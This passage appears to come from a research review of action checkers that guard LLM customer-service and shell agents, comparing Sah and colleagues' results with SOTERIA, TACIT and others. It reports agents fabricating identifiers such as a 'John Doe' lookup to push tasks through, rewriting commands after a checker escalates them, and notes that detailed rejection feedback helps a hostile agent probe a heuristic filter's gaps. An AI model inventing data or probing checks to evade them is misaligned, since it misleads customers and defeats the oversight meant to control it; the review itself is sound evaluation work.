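| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Agents without a checker completed no more tasks safely than agents with one, so blocking can't be the cause of the low figures. Total completion also barely changed, except for a small fall with GLM-4-9B on airline tasks. The models failed most tasks in every version, and nearly all the tasks GPT-OSS-20B completed involved a violation.

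Most of those violations were identifiers that the audit judged to be invented, which it found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one baseline run, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. The checker was poorly suited to stopping such lookups because its prompt told it to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The 94% figure probably excludes most of them, since it is otherwise hard to explain how so many violations got through.

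The audit may also have been too strict. Its definition of a violation includes any identifier that didn't come from the system's own data, which could cover an ID that the customer typed in. Sah and colleagues give an airline run by GPT-OSS-20B as an example of safe recovery. The customer provides an ID, the checker blocks a refund that the rules forbid, and the agent declines the refund and offers to transfer the customer to a person. Yet the table lists no safe successes for that model and checker on airline tasks. Either the run came from outside the main experiment, or the audit counted it as unsafe.

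The clearest drawback was the extra computation. Agents with a checker made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, although part of this came from the added planning step. An ordinary program could check identifiers with far less computation. Sah and colleagues propose one that would reject any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session's tool results, but they didn't test it. Such a program should also accept identifiers that the customer supplies.

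SOTERIA also has rules about where a value must come from, but its results on airline and retail tasks were very different from those of Sah and colleagues. With SOTERIA, Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of these tasks within the rules, many more than without it. This shows that a system can block actions and still have a high rate of safe completion. The difference between the two sets of results doesn't show how much the formal rules contributed, because Claude Opus 4.6 was also much stronger than the two models that Sah and colleagues tested.

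### Does better feedback recover the lost work?

Sah and colleagues describe recovery after a block as rare, with success rates between 6% and 24% after the strictest checker had rejected an action, but these models seldom succeeded even without a setback. Across both versions that had a checker, agents completed 21.3% of the runs with no setback, 18.7% of those in which the only setback was a rejection, and 7.7% of those with both a rejection and a tool error. Harder tasks may cause more rejections and more tool errors, so the setbacks may not explain the whole drop.

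Allowing the agent more attempts with the same message would have helped little. In only 28 runs did the checker reject three proposals in a row. It gave the same reason each time in those runs, and the agent went on to complete just one of the tasks.

Specific feedback appears to work better. TACIT's compiler identifies the expression it can't accept, and agents usually fix the problem in one or two attempts. In ActPlane's tests, agents also complied far more often when a refusal included an explanation. With ShellPlan, agents recovered only some of the time. *ParseGap* recorded 54 harmless runs in which the check escalated a command. Agents rewrote a command in 38 of them and completed 36 of the 54 tasks, 27 through a rewrite.

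Feedback can help an agent recover from a rejected action, but how much it helps depends on the reason for the rejection. If the agent used an unsupported shell feature, it can often write the same operation another way. If it proposed `delete("*.txt")`, a solver's counterexample can identify `notes.txt` as the file at risk, and the agent can then delete the other two files by name. But if the rules forbid a refund, no rewrite will make it acceptable, and the agent should decline or pass the request to a person. A benchmark has to count that as a correct result, or it will record correct enforcement as a failed task.

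Detailed feedback also helps a hostile agent learn what the checker looks for. This is a bigger problem for a heuristic filter such as CARE, which has gaps the agent could find, than for a sound checker.
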